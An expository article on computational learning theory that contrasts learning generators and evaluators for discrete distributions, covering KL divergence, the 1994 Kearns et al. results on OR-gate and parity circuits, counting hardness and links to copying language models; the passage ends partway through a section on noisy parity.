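# Learning to sample from a distribution and learning to compute its probabilities

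## Generators, evaluators and what it means to learn one

A probability distribution assigns every possible outcome a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. A computer can represent a distribution in two ways. A generator is a procedure that turns random bits into an outcome, producing each outcome with its assigned probability. An evaluator is a procedure that takes an outcome and returns its probability. Computational learning theory, which studies what a computer can learn from data in a reasonable amount of time, treats learning a generator and learning an evaluator for an unknown distribution as separate goals, because a learner can sometimes produce one without the other.

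A distribution on two-bit strings might give probability 1/2 to 00, 1/2 to 11, and 0 to 01 and 10. A generator for it flips one fair coin and writes the result twice. An evaluator takes a string and returns 1/2 if its two bits agree and 0 if they don't. For two bits the difference hardly matters, because a table with four rows can be used for both jobs, but a table for 100-bit strings would have about $10^{30}$ rows.

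A language model is also a distribution over texts. Someone who copies a language model from its outputs might want a copy that writes similar text, or one that can also compute how probable a given text is under the original.

### The definitions of 1994

*On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions* (Kearns, Mansour and colleagues, 1994) makes the distinction precise for distributions over strings of $n$ bits. It defines generators and evaluators as circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A class of distributions has *polynomial-size generators* if every distribution $D$ in it has a circuit that takes uniformly random bits and produces output that follows $D$ exactly, with both the circuit's size and the number of random bits below a fixed polynomial in $n$. The class has *polynomial-size evaluators* if every $D$ in it has a polynomial-size circuit that takes a string $y$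 and outputs the probability $D[y]$ in binary. Polynomial growth is the usual criterion for whether a computation is feasible. When $n$ is 100, $n^3$ is a million, while $2^n$ is about $10^{30}$.

The learner knows the class but not which member is the target. It can call an oracle, GEN(D), which takes one unit of time and returns a fresh string from the target. It also receives two tolerances, $\varepsilon$ for the error of its hypothesis and $\delta$ for the chance of failure. Some chance of failure is unavoidable, since about once in a million attempts the first twenty samples from the two-bit distribution above are all 00. A hypothesis is $\varepsilon$-good if its KL divergence from the target is at most $\varepsilon$, and Kearns and colleagues call learning exact when the divergence is 0. The class is *efficiently learnable with a generator* if some algorithm, for every target in the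 class, runs in time polynomial in $n$, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$ and, with probability at least $1-\delta$, outputs an $\varepsilon$-good generator. Efficient learnability with an evaluator is defined the same way, except that the algorithm outputs an $\varepsilon$-good evaluator.

The learner can output any circuit with nearly the same output distribution as the one that produced its samples, not necessarily the original circuit. A hypothesis evaluator must define a probability distribution, with values that sum to 1. Without that condition, a circuit that returned 1 for every string would get a better score than the true distribution.

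### Two measures of error

KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares a target $D$ with a hypothesis $H$ by averaging a log-ratio over strings from the target:

$$\mathrm{KL}(D\,\|\,H)=\sum_y D[y]\,\log_2\frac{D[y]}{H[y]}$$

Suppose the target is the two-bit distribution above and the hypothesis gives each of the four strings probability $\tfrac14$. The strings 00 and 11 each contribute $\tfrac12\log_2\frac{1/2}{1/4}=\tfrac12$ to the divergence. The other two contribute nothing because the target never produces them. The divergence is therefore 1 bit.

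These bits measure the extra length of a code built for the wrong distribution. The best code for the target needs 1 bit per string (send 0 for 00 and 1 for 11), whereas a code built for four equally likely strings needs 2, so it wastes 1 bit per string. In general, a hypothesis that is uniform over all $n$-bit strings has a divergence of at most $n$ bits, and Kearns and colleagues use that as the mark of pure guessing. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) points out that the usual training loss for language models is the target's entropy (in the example, the 1 bit that no code can save) plus the KL divergence, and that a compressor built from the model uses on average at most 2 bits more than this loss.

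Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences $|D[y]-H[y]|$, which equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. For the uniform hypothesis, this difference is largest on the event "the two bits agree", which has probability 1 under the target and 1/2 under the hypothesis, so the distance is 1/2.

If the hypothesis instead writes only 00, the total variation distance is still 1/2, but the KL divergence is infinite because the sum includes a division by zero. In coding terms, a code for a source that emits only 00 has no codeword for 11. This can look absurdly strict, because a hypothesis that agrees almost perfectly with its target still has infinite KL divergence if it never produces one string to which the target gives probability $2^{-100}$, even though the total variation distance is very small.

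This is easy to fix, though, by having the hypothesis output a uniformly random string with some small probability $\lambda$ and its usual choice otherwise. No string then has probability 0, and the penalty on any one string is at most $n+\log_2(1/\lambda)$ bits. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method, the Laplace estimator, which adds one to the count of every outcome before turning counts into probabilities. That works when there are few outcomes, but over all 100-bit strings the added counts would far outnumber any sample that could be collected.

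Small KL divergence forces small total variation distance, by an inequality named after Pinsker:

$$\mathrm{TV}(D,H)\le\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln 2}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(D\,\|\,H)}$$

For the uniform hypothesis, the inequality gives a bound of 0.59, while the true distance is 0.5. The hypothesis that only outputs 00 shows that the inequality has no converse. So an algorithm that learns to within a small KL divergence also learns to within a small total variation distance, but a proof that learning is hard is stronger if it holds for total variation.

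Newer work mostly uses total variation. In *PAC Learning to Sample*, Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis (2026) apply the 1994 idea of learning a generator to languages. The learner sees random members of an unknown language, such as the set of valid Python programs, and must output a sampler close in total variation to the uniform distribution over that language. They point out that this requirement rules out replaying the training examples. If the language has $2^{100}$ strings, a sampler that repeats $m$ memorised ones has a distance of at least $1-m/2^{100}$ from the uniform distribution.

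Scoring a generator by KL divergence is odd because the formula contains $H[y]$, the probability that the hypothesis gives to a string $y$, and the generator's user may have no way to compute it. A proof can still establish that the divergence is small, but the user can't simply measure it.

### Converting one form into the other

With unlimited time, we can turn a generator into an evaluator and an evaluator into a generator. Tewari (2025) describes both conversions in *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?*. To compute a string's probability from a generator that uses $r$ random bits, we run the generator on all $2^r$ settings of those bits and divide the number of settings that produce the string by $2^r$. To draw a sample using an evaluator, we pick a random number $u$ between 0 and 1, add up the probabilities of the strings in a fixed order, and output the string at which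 the running total passes $u$.

Both recipes are useless for 100-bit strings. Drawing samples and counting how often a string appears avoids enumerating the random bits, but it takes too many draws when the string's probability is small. A string of probability $2^{-100}$ appears on average once in $2^{100}$ draws, about $1.3\times10^{30}$, which would take some 40 trillion years at a billion draws a second. Counting works well for large probabilities, and around 900 draws are enough to estimate a probability near 0.1 with a standard error of 0.01. But in a rich distribution, nearly every long string is very improbable.

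In the other direction, the running total may have to include as many as $2^{100}$ strings. Rejection sampling avoids the sum by proposing uniformly random strings and keeping each with a chance proportional to its probability under the target. If the target is uniform over half of all strings, this takes two proposals on average. If the target is the 100-bit version of the example above, where only the all-zeros and all-ones strings have any probability, it takes an average of $2^{99}$ proposals.

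A stronger evaluator would solve this by returning, for any string $y$, the total probability of all strings before $y$ in dictionary order. A binary search could then find where the running total passes $u$ in about 100 queries. So, for sampling, an ordinary evaluator lacks sums over large groups of strings. Mazor and colleagues show that anyone who can compute the probability of each next symbol after any beginning can efficiently compute these dictionary-order totals, and vice versa.

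### The chain rule and next-token models

Next-symbol probabilities are exactly what a language model computes. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for any beginning it calculates a probability for every possible next token. A model that works this way is called autoregressive. The chain rule of probability connects these local numbers to whole texts:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

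In the two-bit example, the first bit is 0 with probability 1/2, and after a 0 the next bit is 0 with probability 1. The product gives 1/2 for 00 and 0 for 01.

An autoregressive model is therefore both a generator and an evaluator. It generates a text by computing the next-token distribution, drawing a token from it, appending that token, and repeating. It evaluates a given text by computing the next-token distribution at each position and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that occur, or adding their logarithms. Generating or evaluating a text of 1,000 tokens requires computing 1,000 next-token distributions.

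KL divergence also obeys a chain rule. The divergence on whole texts is the sum, over positions, of the average divergence between next-token distributions after prefixes drawn from the target. A copy with an average divergence of 0.01 bits at each of 1,000 positions therefore has a divergence of 10 bits on the whole text. Pinsker's bound on the total variation distance is then greater than 1, which is uninformative because that distance never exceeds 1.

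The chain rule holds for every distribution, but Arnon and colleagues emphasise that this doesn't guarantee an efficient next-token model, because the conditional distributions in the product may take a great deal of computation to evaluate or even to sample from. They discuss an example, which they credit to Wu, where each string is the product of two large random primes followed by the primes themselves. Generating such a string is easy, and so is evaluating a finished one, by checking that the last two numbers are primes of the right size and that they multiply to the first. But a model that writes from left to right has to produce the product first and then work out the primes from the product alone, so it would have to be able to factor large numbers.

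Multiplying primes is the standard candidate for a one-way function, a function that is easy to compute but hard to invert on typical outputs. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but much of cryptography and several of the impossibility results about learning distributions depend on the assumption that they do.

Some real text may be like the factoring example. Fortnow observes in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* that training data often come from distributions that some process can sample, or from more complex ones, while the learned model represents a much narrower kind, whose probabilities are computable. A language model's probability for a text can be computed whether or not anyone could compute the probability of that text under the process that produced the training data.

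### What the learner is given and what it must produce

In the 1994 definitions, the learner always receives samples, and only the required output varies. Later papers also let the type of access vary. *On the Quantum versus Classical Learnability of Discrete Distributions* (Sweke, Seifert and colleagues, 2020) defines one oracle for ordinary samples and another for quantum samples. *Free Fermion Distributions Are Hard to Learn* (2023) gives a single definition in which both the oracle and the required output, a generator or an evaluator, can be specified. The type of access is easy to confuse with the required output. For example, a customer who can read a model's probabilities through a paid service receives probabilities as input. Whether the customer has learned an evaluator depends on whether they can still compute those probabilities after the service closes their account.

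Researchers have studied two kinds of access to language models that go beyond plain samples. One is conditional sampling, in which the learner chooses a beginning and receives a random continuation. Liu and Moitra (2024), in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, give an efficient algorithm that uses this access to learn a copy of a target model with low rank. Low rank means roughly that a short list of numbers can summarise everything a beginning implies about what comes after it. Hidden Markov models, an early kind of language model in which an unseen state changes from step to step, are a special case. The copy can then generate any number of samples without further queries to the target.

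Probability access lets the learner submit any beginning of a text and read the log-probability of every possible next token. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) shows that this is enough to copy any model whose table of log-probabilities is close to a low-rank matrix. The paper also tests this assumption on OLMo2-1b, a small open model. The approximation error fell roughly as the rank to the power −0.1, but the theorem needs a much steeper power law. The guarantee therefore doesn't yet cover OLMo2-1b, although the model seems to have the right kind of structure.

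For a person copying a language model, the combinations look like this:

| What the person can get | A copy that writes text (generator) | A copy that returns probabilities (evaluator) |
|---|---|---|
| Samples: complete texts from the model | Write new texts with the right frequencies, as in the 1994 definition | Put a probability on any text without ever having seen one of the model's probabilities |
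| Conditional samples: continuations of chosen beginnings | Efficient for low-rank targets (Liu and Moitra) | Estimate next-token frequencies from repeated continuations, then apply the chain rule |
| Probabilities: next-token log-probabilities after any beginning | Efficient when the log-probabilities are close enough to low rank (Golowich and colleagues) | Go on returning probabilities after the access ends |

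Moving down a row can turn an apparently impossible task into a feasible one. The usual evidence is the noisy parity problem. The learner sees random bit strings, each labeled by whether the bits at a secret set of positions have an odd or even sum, but a fixed fraction of the labels are wrong. The noisy parity assumption is that no efficient algorithm can find the secret set. Simple sequence models, including hidden Markov models and models of logit rank 2, can encode this problem, so under this assumption no efficient algorithm can learn them in general from plain samples. Conditional samples are enough for hidden Markov models, and log-probabilities are enough for models of low logit rank.

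A learner may also see less than the complete text. For example, many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, but a service may show only the answer. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) studies a simplified version in which one next-token rule with $d$ parameters runs for $d^2$ steps. A learner who sees every step needs about $d/\varepsilon$ runs, while one who sees only the last token needs about $d^2/\varepsilon$. Computation is a bigger obstacle than the extra data. An efficient algorithm exists for learners who see the full runs, but under the noisy parity assumption, none exists for learners who see only the last token.

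Even very generous access to a distribution does not guarantee a generator. *A computational phase transition for learning-to-sample from Ising models* (2026) constructs models of interacting two-valued variables for which, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient learner can produce fresh typical samples, even when given both training samples and the model's exact parameters.

### No small evaluator, or one that nobody can find

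A learner can fail to produce an evaluator either because no small evaluator exists or because one exists but the learner can't find it from the samples.

The evidence for non-existence comes from counting problems. In one such problem, every requirement in a list has the form "this variable or that variable must be true". Finding a solution is trivial, since setting every variable to true satisfies every requirement. With the two requirements "a or b" and "b or c", 5 of the 8 possible settings are solutions, but nobody knows an efficient way to count the solutions for long lists. This general counting problem is as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are quick to check. All such counting problems form the class #P, and a task at least as hard as everything in #P is called #P-hard.

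A random setting of $n$ variables satisfies the list with probability equal to the number of solutions divided by $2^n$, so computing this probability is equivalent to counting the solutions. Kearns and colleagues use this to show that some circuits of OR gates are easy to run as generators but have no polynomial-size evaluators unless small circuits can solve every problem in #P. If small circuits can't, no amount of data or kind of access would make it possible to learn a polynomial-size evaluator for these distributions, because none exists.

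The noisy parity distributions in the same paper are examples of the other failure. They have small evaluators, and anyone who knew the secret set could write one down. But under the noisy parity assumption, an efficient learner with only samples can't find one.

There are also distributions for which a learner can find an evaluator but not a generator. Naor constructed examples in *Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation*, and Sweke and colleagues therefore call the two learning problems incomparable.

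An ordinary autoregressive language model is itself a reasonably small evaluator for its texts. A person who fails to obtain an evaluator has therefore failed to find one that exists, and better access may solve the problem. But if the model uses hidden reasoning, the probability of a visible answer is a sum over every chain of reasoning that could have led to it. The hidden tokens have the same role as a generator's random bits, and even the model's owner may have no efficient way to compute the sum.

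## Circuits of OR gates: an exact generator whose probabilities are intractable

An OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Kearns and colleagues define a *k-OR distribution* as the output of a single layer of $n$ OR gates, each reading at most $k$ bits from a shared pool of fair random bits. The number of bits a gate reads is its fan-in. Samples show the gates' outputs but not the pool, which is hidden like the hidden variables in some neural generative models.

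The smallest interesting example has two gates and three random bits. Gate 1 reads $a$ and $b$, and gate 2 reads $b$ and $c$. Both gates output 0 only if all three bits are 0, so the output 00 has probability 1/8. The outputs 01 and 10 also have probability 1/8 each, and 11 has the remaining 5/8. If the gates shared no bits, they would be independent, and 00 would have probability 1/16.

Any number of gates may read the same bit, so even gates of fan-in 3 can produce correlations among many outputs. Large fan-ins make the distribution easier to learn. A gate with 25 inputs outputs 0 about once in 34 million runs, so a thousand such gates all output 1 except in about 3 runs out of 100,000. A hypothesis that gives nearly all its probability to the all-ones string and spreads the rest evenly over the other strings is then both a good generator and a good evaluator. Kearns and colleagues show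 that this works whenever every fan-in is above $\log_2(2n^2/\varepsilon)$.

### A probability that counts solutions

The two-gate circuit outputs 11 exactly when its input bits satisfy both "a or b" and "b or c". This is the small counting problem from the previous section, and 5 of the 8 possible inputs solve it, so the probability of 11 is 5/8. Logicians call such a list of requirements a monotone 2-CNF formula, and each requirement a clause. If a circuit has one gate per clause, the probability that it outputs all ones is the number of solutions divided by $2^n$, where $n$ is now the number of variables. Valiant proved in 1979 that counting the solutions of such formulas is #P-hard.

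This doesn't yet rule out small evaluators. Each distribution in a class may have its own evaluator, and an evaluator made for a single formula could simply have the answer for the all-ones string built in. Kearns and colleagues therefore construct one circuit for each $n$ whose different outputs encode all the formulas on $n$ variables. The circuit has these parts:

- a random bit $x_i$ for each variable, and a random bit $z_{ij}$ for each of the $\ell=n(n-1)/2$ pairs of variables;
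- for each pair, a control output $w_{ij}$ that reads only $z_{ij}$ and so copies it;
- for each pair, a clause output $y_{ij}$ that reads $x_i$, $x_j$ and $z_{ij}$.

To encode a formula $f$, take the output string in which every $y_{ij}$ is 1, and $w_{ij}$ is 0 if the clause "$x_i$ or $x_j$" appears in $f$ and 1 if it doesn't. Where $w_{ij}$ is 1, $z_{ij}$ must be 1 too, so $y_{ij}$ is 1 whatever the variables are, and the clause is switched off. Where $w_{ij}$ is 0, $z_{ij}$ must be 0, and $y_{ij}$ can be 1 only if $x_i$ or $x_j$ is 1. The circuit therefore produces this string exactly when all $\ell$ switches have the right values and the variables satisfy $f$:

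$$\Pr[\text{string for } f]=\frac{1}{2^{\ell}}\cdot\frac{\text{number of solutions of } f}{2^{n}}$$

With three variables there are three pairs, so the circuit has six random bits and six gates. For the formula "($x_1$ or $x_2$) and ($x_2$ or $x_3$)", 5 of the 64 settings of the random bits produce the chosen string, so the string has probability 5/64. Multiplying by 64 gives 5, the number of solutions.

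An evaluator for this one circuit could count the solutions of every monotone 2-CNF formula on $n$ variables. If polynomial-size evaluators existed for all $n$, polynomial-size circuits could solve every problem in #P, which researchers consider very unlikely. Each gate in the construction reads at most three bits, so the result holds for every $k\ge 3$.

The difficulty comes from the ones in the output. The probability that a given group of gates all output 0 is easy to compute from the wiring diagram. If the gates read $m$ distinct bits in total, it is $2^{-m}$. But a gate can output 1 in several ways, and the obvious method is to add and subtract the probabilities that groups of gates all output 0. For the two-gate circuit, the probability of 11 is $1-\tfrac14-\tfrac14+\tfrac18=\tfrac58$. For a string with 100 ones, the same sum has $2^{100}$ terms.

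### Rebuilding the circuit from samples

Although exact evaluators are probably intractable, Kearns and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that learns an exact generator for a $k$-OR distribution when $k$ is small. The algorithm recovers the target circuit, up to the names of the hidden bits.

The algorithm relies on the probabilities of zeros. Let $S_i$ be the set of hidden bits that gate $i$ reads. Then for any group of gates,

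$$\Pr[\text{all gates in the group output } 0]=2^{-|\text{union of their sets } S_i|}$$

The learner estimates the left side by counting samples. The right side can only be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so the estimate only has to be accurate enough to identify the correct power of two. That power gives the exact size of the union, so the learner can reach zero error even though the sample frequencies are noisy.

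Suppose two gates each output 0 a quarter of the time and both output 0 at once an eighth of the time. Each gate then has fan-in 2, and together they have 3 distinct input bits, so they share $2+2-3=1$ bit. In 1,000 samples, both outputs would be 0 about 125 times, give or take 10 or so, compared with about 63 times if the gates shared no bits and 250 if they shared both.

Looking at pairs of gates is not always enough. Suppose there are three gates of fan-in 2 and every pair shares exactly one bit. The gates could form a triangle, reading $ab$, $bc$ and $ac$, or a star, reading $ab$, $bc$ and $bd$. Every pair outputs two zeros one time in eight in both circuits. But all three gates output 0 with probability 1/8 in the triangle, which has three hidden bits, and 1/16 in the star, which has four. The inclusion–exclusion formula turns these unions into the number of bits common to all three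 gates:

$$|S_1\cap S_2\cap S_3|=|S_1\cup S_2\cup S_3|-(2+2+2)+(1+1+1)$$

This gives 0 for the triangle and 1 for the star.

The algorithm uses such intersections to add one gate at a time. It sorts the hidden bits found so far into *basic blocks*, putting two bits in the same block if exactly the same gates read them. Bits in a block are interchangeable, so the learner only has to find how many bits the new gate reads from each block and connect the gate to any that many. If the total is less than the gate's fan-in, the learner adds new bits to make up the difference. After the first two gates of the example, $a$, $b$ and $c$ are in separate blocks. If the third gate reads one bit from the block of $a$ and one from the block of $c$, the circuit is the triangle. If it reads only $b$ from the existing blocks, the learner adds a new bit $d$ and obtains the star.

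A block's definition may mention every gate rebuilt so far, which looks like a serious problem. If 50 gates read three separate bits each, they all output 0 only once in $2^{150}$ runs, so nobody could estimate that probability by counting. Two facts let the learner work with small groups instead:

- At most $k$ conditions of the form "gate $j$ reads this bit" or "gate $j$ doesn't" are enough to single out a block. A gate that reads the block narrows the candidates to at most $k$ bits, and every further condition worth adding removes at least one.
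- By a theorem of Kahn, Linial and Samorodnitsky, the sizes of all intersections of up to $2\log_2 k+2$ of the sets involved determine the sizes of the larger intersections too. The learner can try every way of wiring the new gate to the bits in these sets until the small intersections match.

The learner therefore never has to observe more than $2\log_2 k+2$ gates at once. The rarest event it has to measure has probability at least $(2k)^{-2k}$, which is 1/256 for $k=2$ and about 1 in 17 million for $k=4$.

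With logarithms to base 2, the total running time is

$$O\!\left(n^2(2k)^{2k+\log k+1}\left(\log^2 k+\log\frac{n}{\delta}\right)\right)$$

The error $\varepsilon$ doesn't appear in the bound because the result is exact. Doubling the number of gates makes the bound a little more than four times as large, but the bound grows much faster with $k$. The factor $(2k)^{2k+\log k+1}$ is 4,096 for $k=2$, about 8.6 billion for $k=4$ and about $10^{24}$ for $k=8$. The algorithm is polynomial for any fixed $k$, but once $k$ is around $\log n$ the bound grows slightly faster than any polynomial in $n$.

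When the algorithm succeeds, the learner has the complete wiring diagram. It can draw new samples, see which outputs depend on each other and compute the joint probabilities of any small set of outputs. It can also discard its training samples, whereas the generator for the hidden-coin distributions in the same paper must keep them. But the learner has no known efficient way to compute the probabilities of some complete output strings.

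### Exact probabilities and good approximations

The counting argument rules out efficient exact learning with an evaluator, provided that polynomial-size circuits can't solve every problem in #P. Since a generator can be learned exactly for fixed $k$, this separates the two tasks.

The ordinary definition of learning requires less than exact evaluation, though. An $\varepsilon$-good evaluator only needs a small KL divergence, which is an average over strings drawn from the target, so it can be badly wrong about strings that almost never appear. The counting argument is about particular strings chosen to encode formulas. Kearns and colleagues call it "unlikely" that OR distributions are efficiently learnable with an evaluator, but they don't prove it impossible. Tewari summarises the result as showing that no efficient evaluator exists under a standard assumption, but it shows this only for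 exact evaluators.

The circuit in the proof illustrates the difference, because its typical outputs are easy to evaluate. The control outputs give every $z_{ij}$. About half of these are 0, and for those pairs the clause output is "$x_i$ or $x_j$". If it is 0, both variables are 0. If it is 1 and one variable is known to be 0, the other must be 1. This determines every variable as long as each one shares a clause with $z_{ij} = 0$ with another variable that is 0.

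Any given partner meets both conditions with probability 1/4, so a variable has no suitable partner with probability $(3/4)^{n-1}$. For 100 variables, the chance that this happens to any of them is less than one in 10 billion. Otherwise, only one setting of the random bits could have produced the output, so the output's probability is exactly $2^{-(n+\ell)}$. An evaluator can return this value for every string it can decode and spread the small remaining probability evenly over the other strings. For 100 variables, its KL divergence from the target is below a millionth of a bit. These circuits therefore probably have no small exact evaluator, but they do have a small one that is almost perfect by this standard measure.

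### Approximating the hard outputs

The probabilities of some output strings are hard to approximate, even roughly. *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* (Roth, 1993) had already shown that approximating the number of solutions is intractable for most of the restricted kinds of formula it covers.

Later results on graphs show where the difficulty begins for gates of fan-in 2. A circuit of these gates can be drawn as a graph, with a point for each hidden bit and a line for each gate, joining the two bits it reads. All gates output 1 exactly when the bits that are 0 form an independent set, meaning that no line joins any two of them. The probability of the all-ones output is therefore the number of independent sets divided by 2^n, where n is the number of hidden bits.

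An algorithm by Weitz approximates this number to within any chosen percentage in polynomial time if no point has more than five lines. Sly (2010) later proved, in *Computational Transition at the Uniqueness Threshold*, that if points may have six or more lines, no such algorithm works for all graphs unless efficient randomised algorithms can solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Exact counting is already #P-hard when points have at most three lines.

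The change between five and six comes from a model of gases in statistical physics, in which each independent set has a weight $\lambda^{s}$, where $s$ is its number of points. With at most $d$ lines per point, the critical value is

$$\lambda_c(d)=\frac{(d-1)^{d-1}}{(d-2)^d}$$

Ordinary counting gives every set the same weight, so $\lambda=1$. The critical value is about 1.05 for $d=5$ and 0.76 for $d=6$, so $\lambda=1$ is below it when $d=5$ and above it when $d=6$.

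Weitz's algorithm makes OR distributions learnable with an evaluator when each gate has fan-in at most 2 and each hidden bit feeds at most five gates. If a gate outputs 0, all its input bits must be 0. If a gate outputs 1 and one of its two input bits is forced to be 0, the other must be 1. Removing all the forced bits leaves a smaller circuit of the same kind whose gates all output 1. The algorithm can therefore approximate the probability of any output string, and also of any prefix, since the first few gates form a circuit of the same kind.

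We can build a proper evaluator by going through the outputs in order, as a language model goes through tokens. At each output, we approximate the probabilities of 0 and 1 given the earlier outputs, then rescale the two to add up to 1. The learner can learn this evaluator efficiently because it can first reconstruct the circuit from samples. Computing the exact probability of an output string can still be #P-hard.

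Larger gates also have hard cases. *Approximation via Correlation Decay when Strong Spatial Mixing Fails* (2015) covers the equivalent problem for gates with $k$ inputs. When a hidden bit may feed $5\cdot2^{k/2}$ or more gates (20 for $k=4$), it is NP-hard to approximate the number of solutions even within an exponentially large factor. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

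These are worst-case results about the all-ones output of particular circuits, which may almost never occur. For example, if a circuit has 1,100 gates of fan-in 2 and each hidden bit feeds at most six of them, then each gate shares a bit with at most 10 others, so we can pick 100 gates that have no bits in common. Each of those 100 gates outputs 1 with probability 3/4, independently of the others, so the all-ones output has a probability of at most $(3/4)^{100}$, or about 3 in 10 trillion. An evaluator could be very wrong about that string and still have a tiny average error.

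### Whether typical outputs can be hard

No published proof seems to settle whether all OR distributions with small gates can be learned with an $\varepsilon$-good evaluator. The closest result is for circuits that also have AND and NOT gates. *Efficient inference of interventional distributions* (Bhattacharyya, Gayen and colleagues, 2021) shows that for these circuits, even finding an evaluator that is close in total variation distance is hard.

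Their proof uses evaluators to compare two circuits. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the circuits' output distributions. With good evaluators for both, we can draw strings $y$ from $P$ and average the quantity

$$\max\left(0,\,1-\frac{Q[y]}{P[y]}\right)$$

This estimates the total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$. Deciding whether that distance is at most 1/3 or at least 2/3 is as hard as any problem that has a statistical zero-knowledge proof. Such a proof convinces someone of an answer while revealing almost nothing else. These problems include graph isomorphism, which asks whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their points. An efficient algorithm for finding the evaluators would therefore give efficient randomised algorithms for all these problems.

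An evaluator can be wrong about rare strings and still be close in total variation distance, so rare strings can't be the source of this hardness. But the argument doesn't extend to a single layer of OR gates, because nobody has shown that comparing two OR distributions is similarly hard.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues also show that approximating the probability of every output to within a constant factor is hard for general circuits, because anyone who could do it could also tell whether a given output is possible. For circuits of OR gates, that question is easy. One sets to 0 every bit read by a gate that should output 0, sets all other bits to 1, and checks whether the circuit produces the desired output. If this setting fails, no other will work. A hardness proof for OR circuits would therefore have to use the difficulty of counting the settings that produce an output.

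Such a proof would also have consequences for cryptography. *Founding Quantum Cryptography on Quantum Advantage, or, Towards Cryptography from #P-Hardness* (2024) describes a 1990 result of Impagliazzo and Levin: if one-way functions don't exist, efficient algorithms can approximate the probabilities of typical outputs for every distribution that an ordinary computer can sample efficiently. So proving that these approximations are hard for an efficiently samplable family of OR circuits would also prove that one-way functions exist. *A Meta-Complexity Characterization of Quantum Cryptography* (2024) proves a similar result for distributions sampled by quantum computers, replacing one-way functions with a quantum relative called "one-way puzzles".

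Research on quantum circuits has gone further beyond the worst case. *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (2026) studies a random family of quantum circuits and shows that an algorithm that computes exact output probabilities for 8/9 of them could be used to solve every problem in #P. With current techniques, proving that ordinary computers can't even approximately sample from these circuits would require the same hardness for approximate probabilities, with an allowed error of about $2^{-n}$ divided by a polynomial in $n$. The hardness of this approximation is still a conjecture.

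## Parity circuits: learnable both ways until noise is added

A parity gate adds its input bits modulo 2, so it outputs 1 exactly when an odd number of them are 1. Suppose we replace the OR gates in the previous section's circuits with parity gates, still arranged in one layer that reads from a shared pool of hidden fair bits. Kearns and colleagues show that an efficient learner can then find both an exact generator and an exact evaluator from samples, even if the gates have many inputs.

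The counting problem goes away because parity is linear. The settings of the hidden bits that produce a given output are the solutions of a system of linear equations, one per gate. For a given circuit, every solvable system has the same number of solutions, so an evaluator only has to check whether an output is possible.

### Fixed sums and fresh coins

The learning algorithm relies on the lemma that each output bit, taken in order, is either a fixed sum (modulo 2) of some earlier output bits or a fair coin flip independent of all the earlier bits. No output bit can be, say, 70% predictable from the earlier ones, because a sum of hidden fair bits either cancels completely and is always 0, or contains at least one uncancelled bit and is 0 exactly half the time.

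For example, take four hidden bits and four gates:

$$y_1=a+b,\qquad y_2=b+c,\qquad y_3=a+c,\qquad y_4=c+d$$

The first output is a coin flip. The second is an independent coin flip, because $y_1$ carries no information about $c$. The third equals $y_1+y_2$, since $b$ appears twice in that sum and cancels. The fourth is another independent coin flip, because no other gate takes $d$ as input.

The learner sees only samples. Suppose the first three are 1011, 0110 and 1010. For each output bit, the learner looks for coefficients $u_1,u_2,\dots$, each 0 or 1, that express the bit as a sum of earlier ones:

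- For $y_2=u_1y_1$, the sample 0110 requires $1=u_1\cdot 0$, which is impossible, so $y_2$ is a fresh coin.
- For $y_3=u_1y_1+u_2y_2$, the sample 1011 gives $u_1=1$ and 0110 gives $u_2=1$. The sample 1010 agrees, so $y_3=y_1+y_2$.
- For $y_4=u_1y_1+u_2y_2+u_3y_3$, the sample 1011 requires $u_1+u_3=1$ and 1010 requires $u_1+u_3=0$, so $y_4$ is a fresh coin.

If no sum of earlier bits fits all the samples, the bit must be fresh, but a wrong sum may fit by chance. Each wrong sum fits each new sample with probability 1/2, and there are at most $2^{i-1}$ candidate sums for the $i$-th bit. For 100 output bits, 120 samples are enough to bring the total chance of a mistake below one in a million. Gaussian elimination, which solves equations by adding them together, finds the coefficients quickly.

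The resulting generator flips coins for $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_4$ and computes $y_3$. It also works as an evaluator, because if $\ell$ of the output bits are coin flips, every string that satisfies the fixed sums has probability $2^{-\ell}$ and every other string has probability 0. Here $\ell=3$, so 1101 has probability 1/8 and 1111 has probability 0. Counting confirms this, because the 16 settings of the hidden bits produce 8 different strings, with two settings for each. Neither generating nor evaluating requires the number of hidden bits, which the learner never recovers.

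The same method works for Clifford circuits, which Hinsche, Ioannou and colleagues (2022) study in *A single T-gate makes distribution learning hard*. These circuits use a restricted set of quantum gates that ordinary computers can simulate efficiently. The measured output of a Clifford circuit is uniform over the solutions of some linear equations modulo 2. About $n+\log_2(1/\delta)$ samples are enough to recover the equations with probability at least $1-\delta$, and the equations again give both a generator and an evaluator.

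### Flipping one bit

We can write the noisy parity problem from the first section as a distribution over $n$-bit strings. The first $n-1$ bits are fair coins, and the last is the parity of a secret subset $S$ of them, flipped with probability $\eta$. Without the flips, this is a parity distribution with a single fixed sum. With $\eta=0.1$, even the correct sum contradicts about one sample in ten, so a contradiction no longer rules out a candidate sum.

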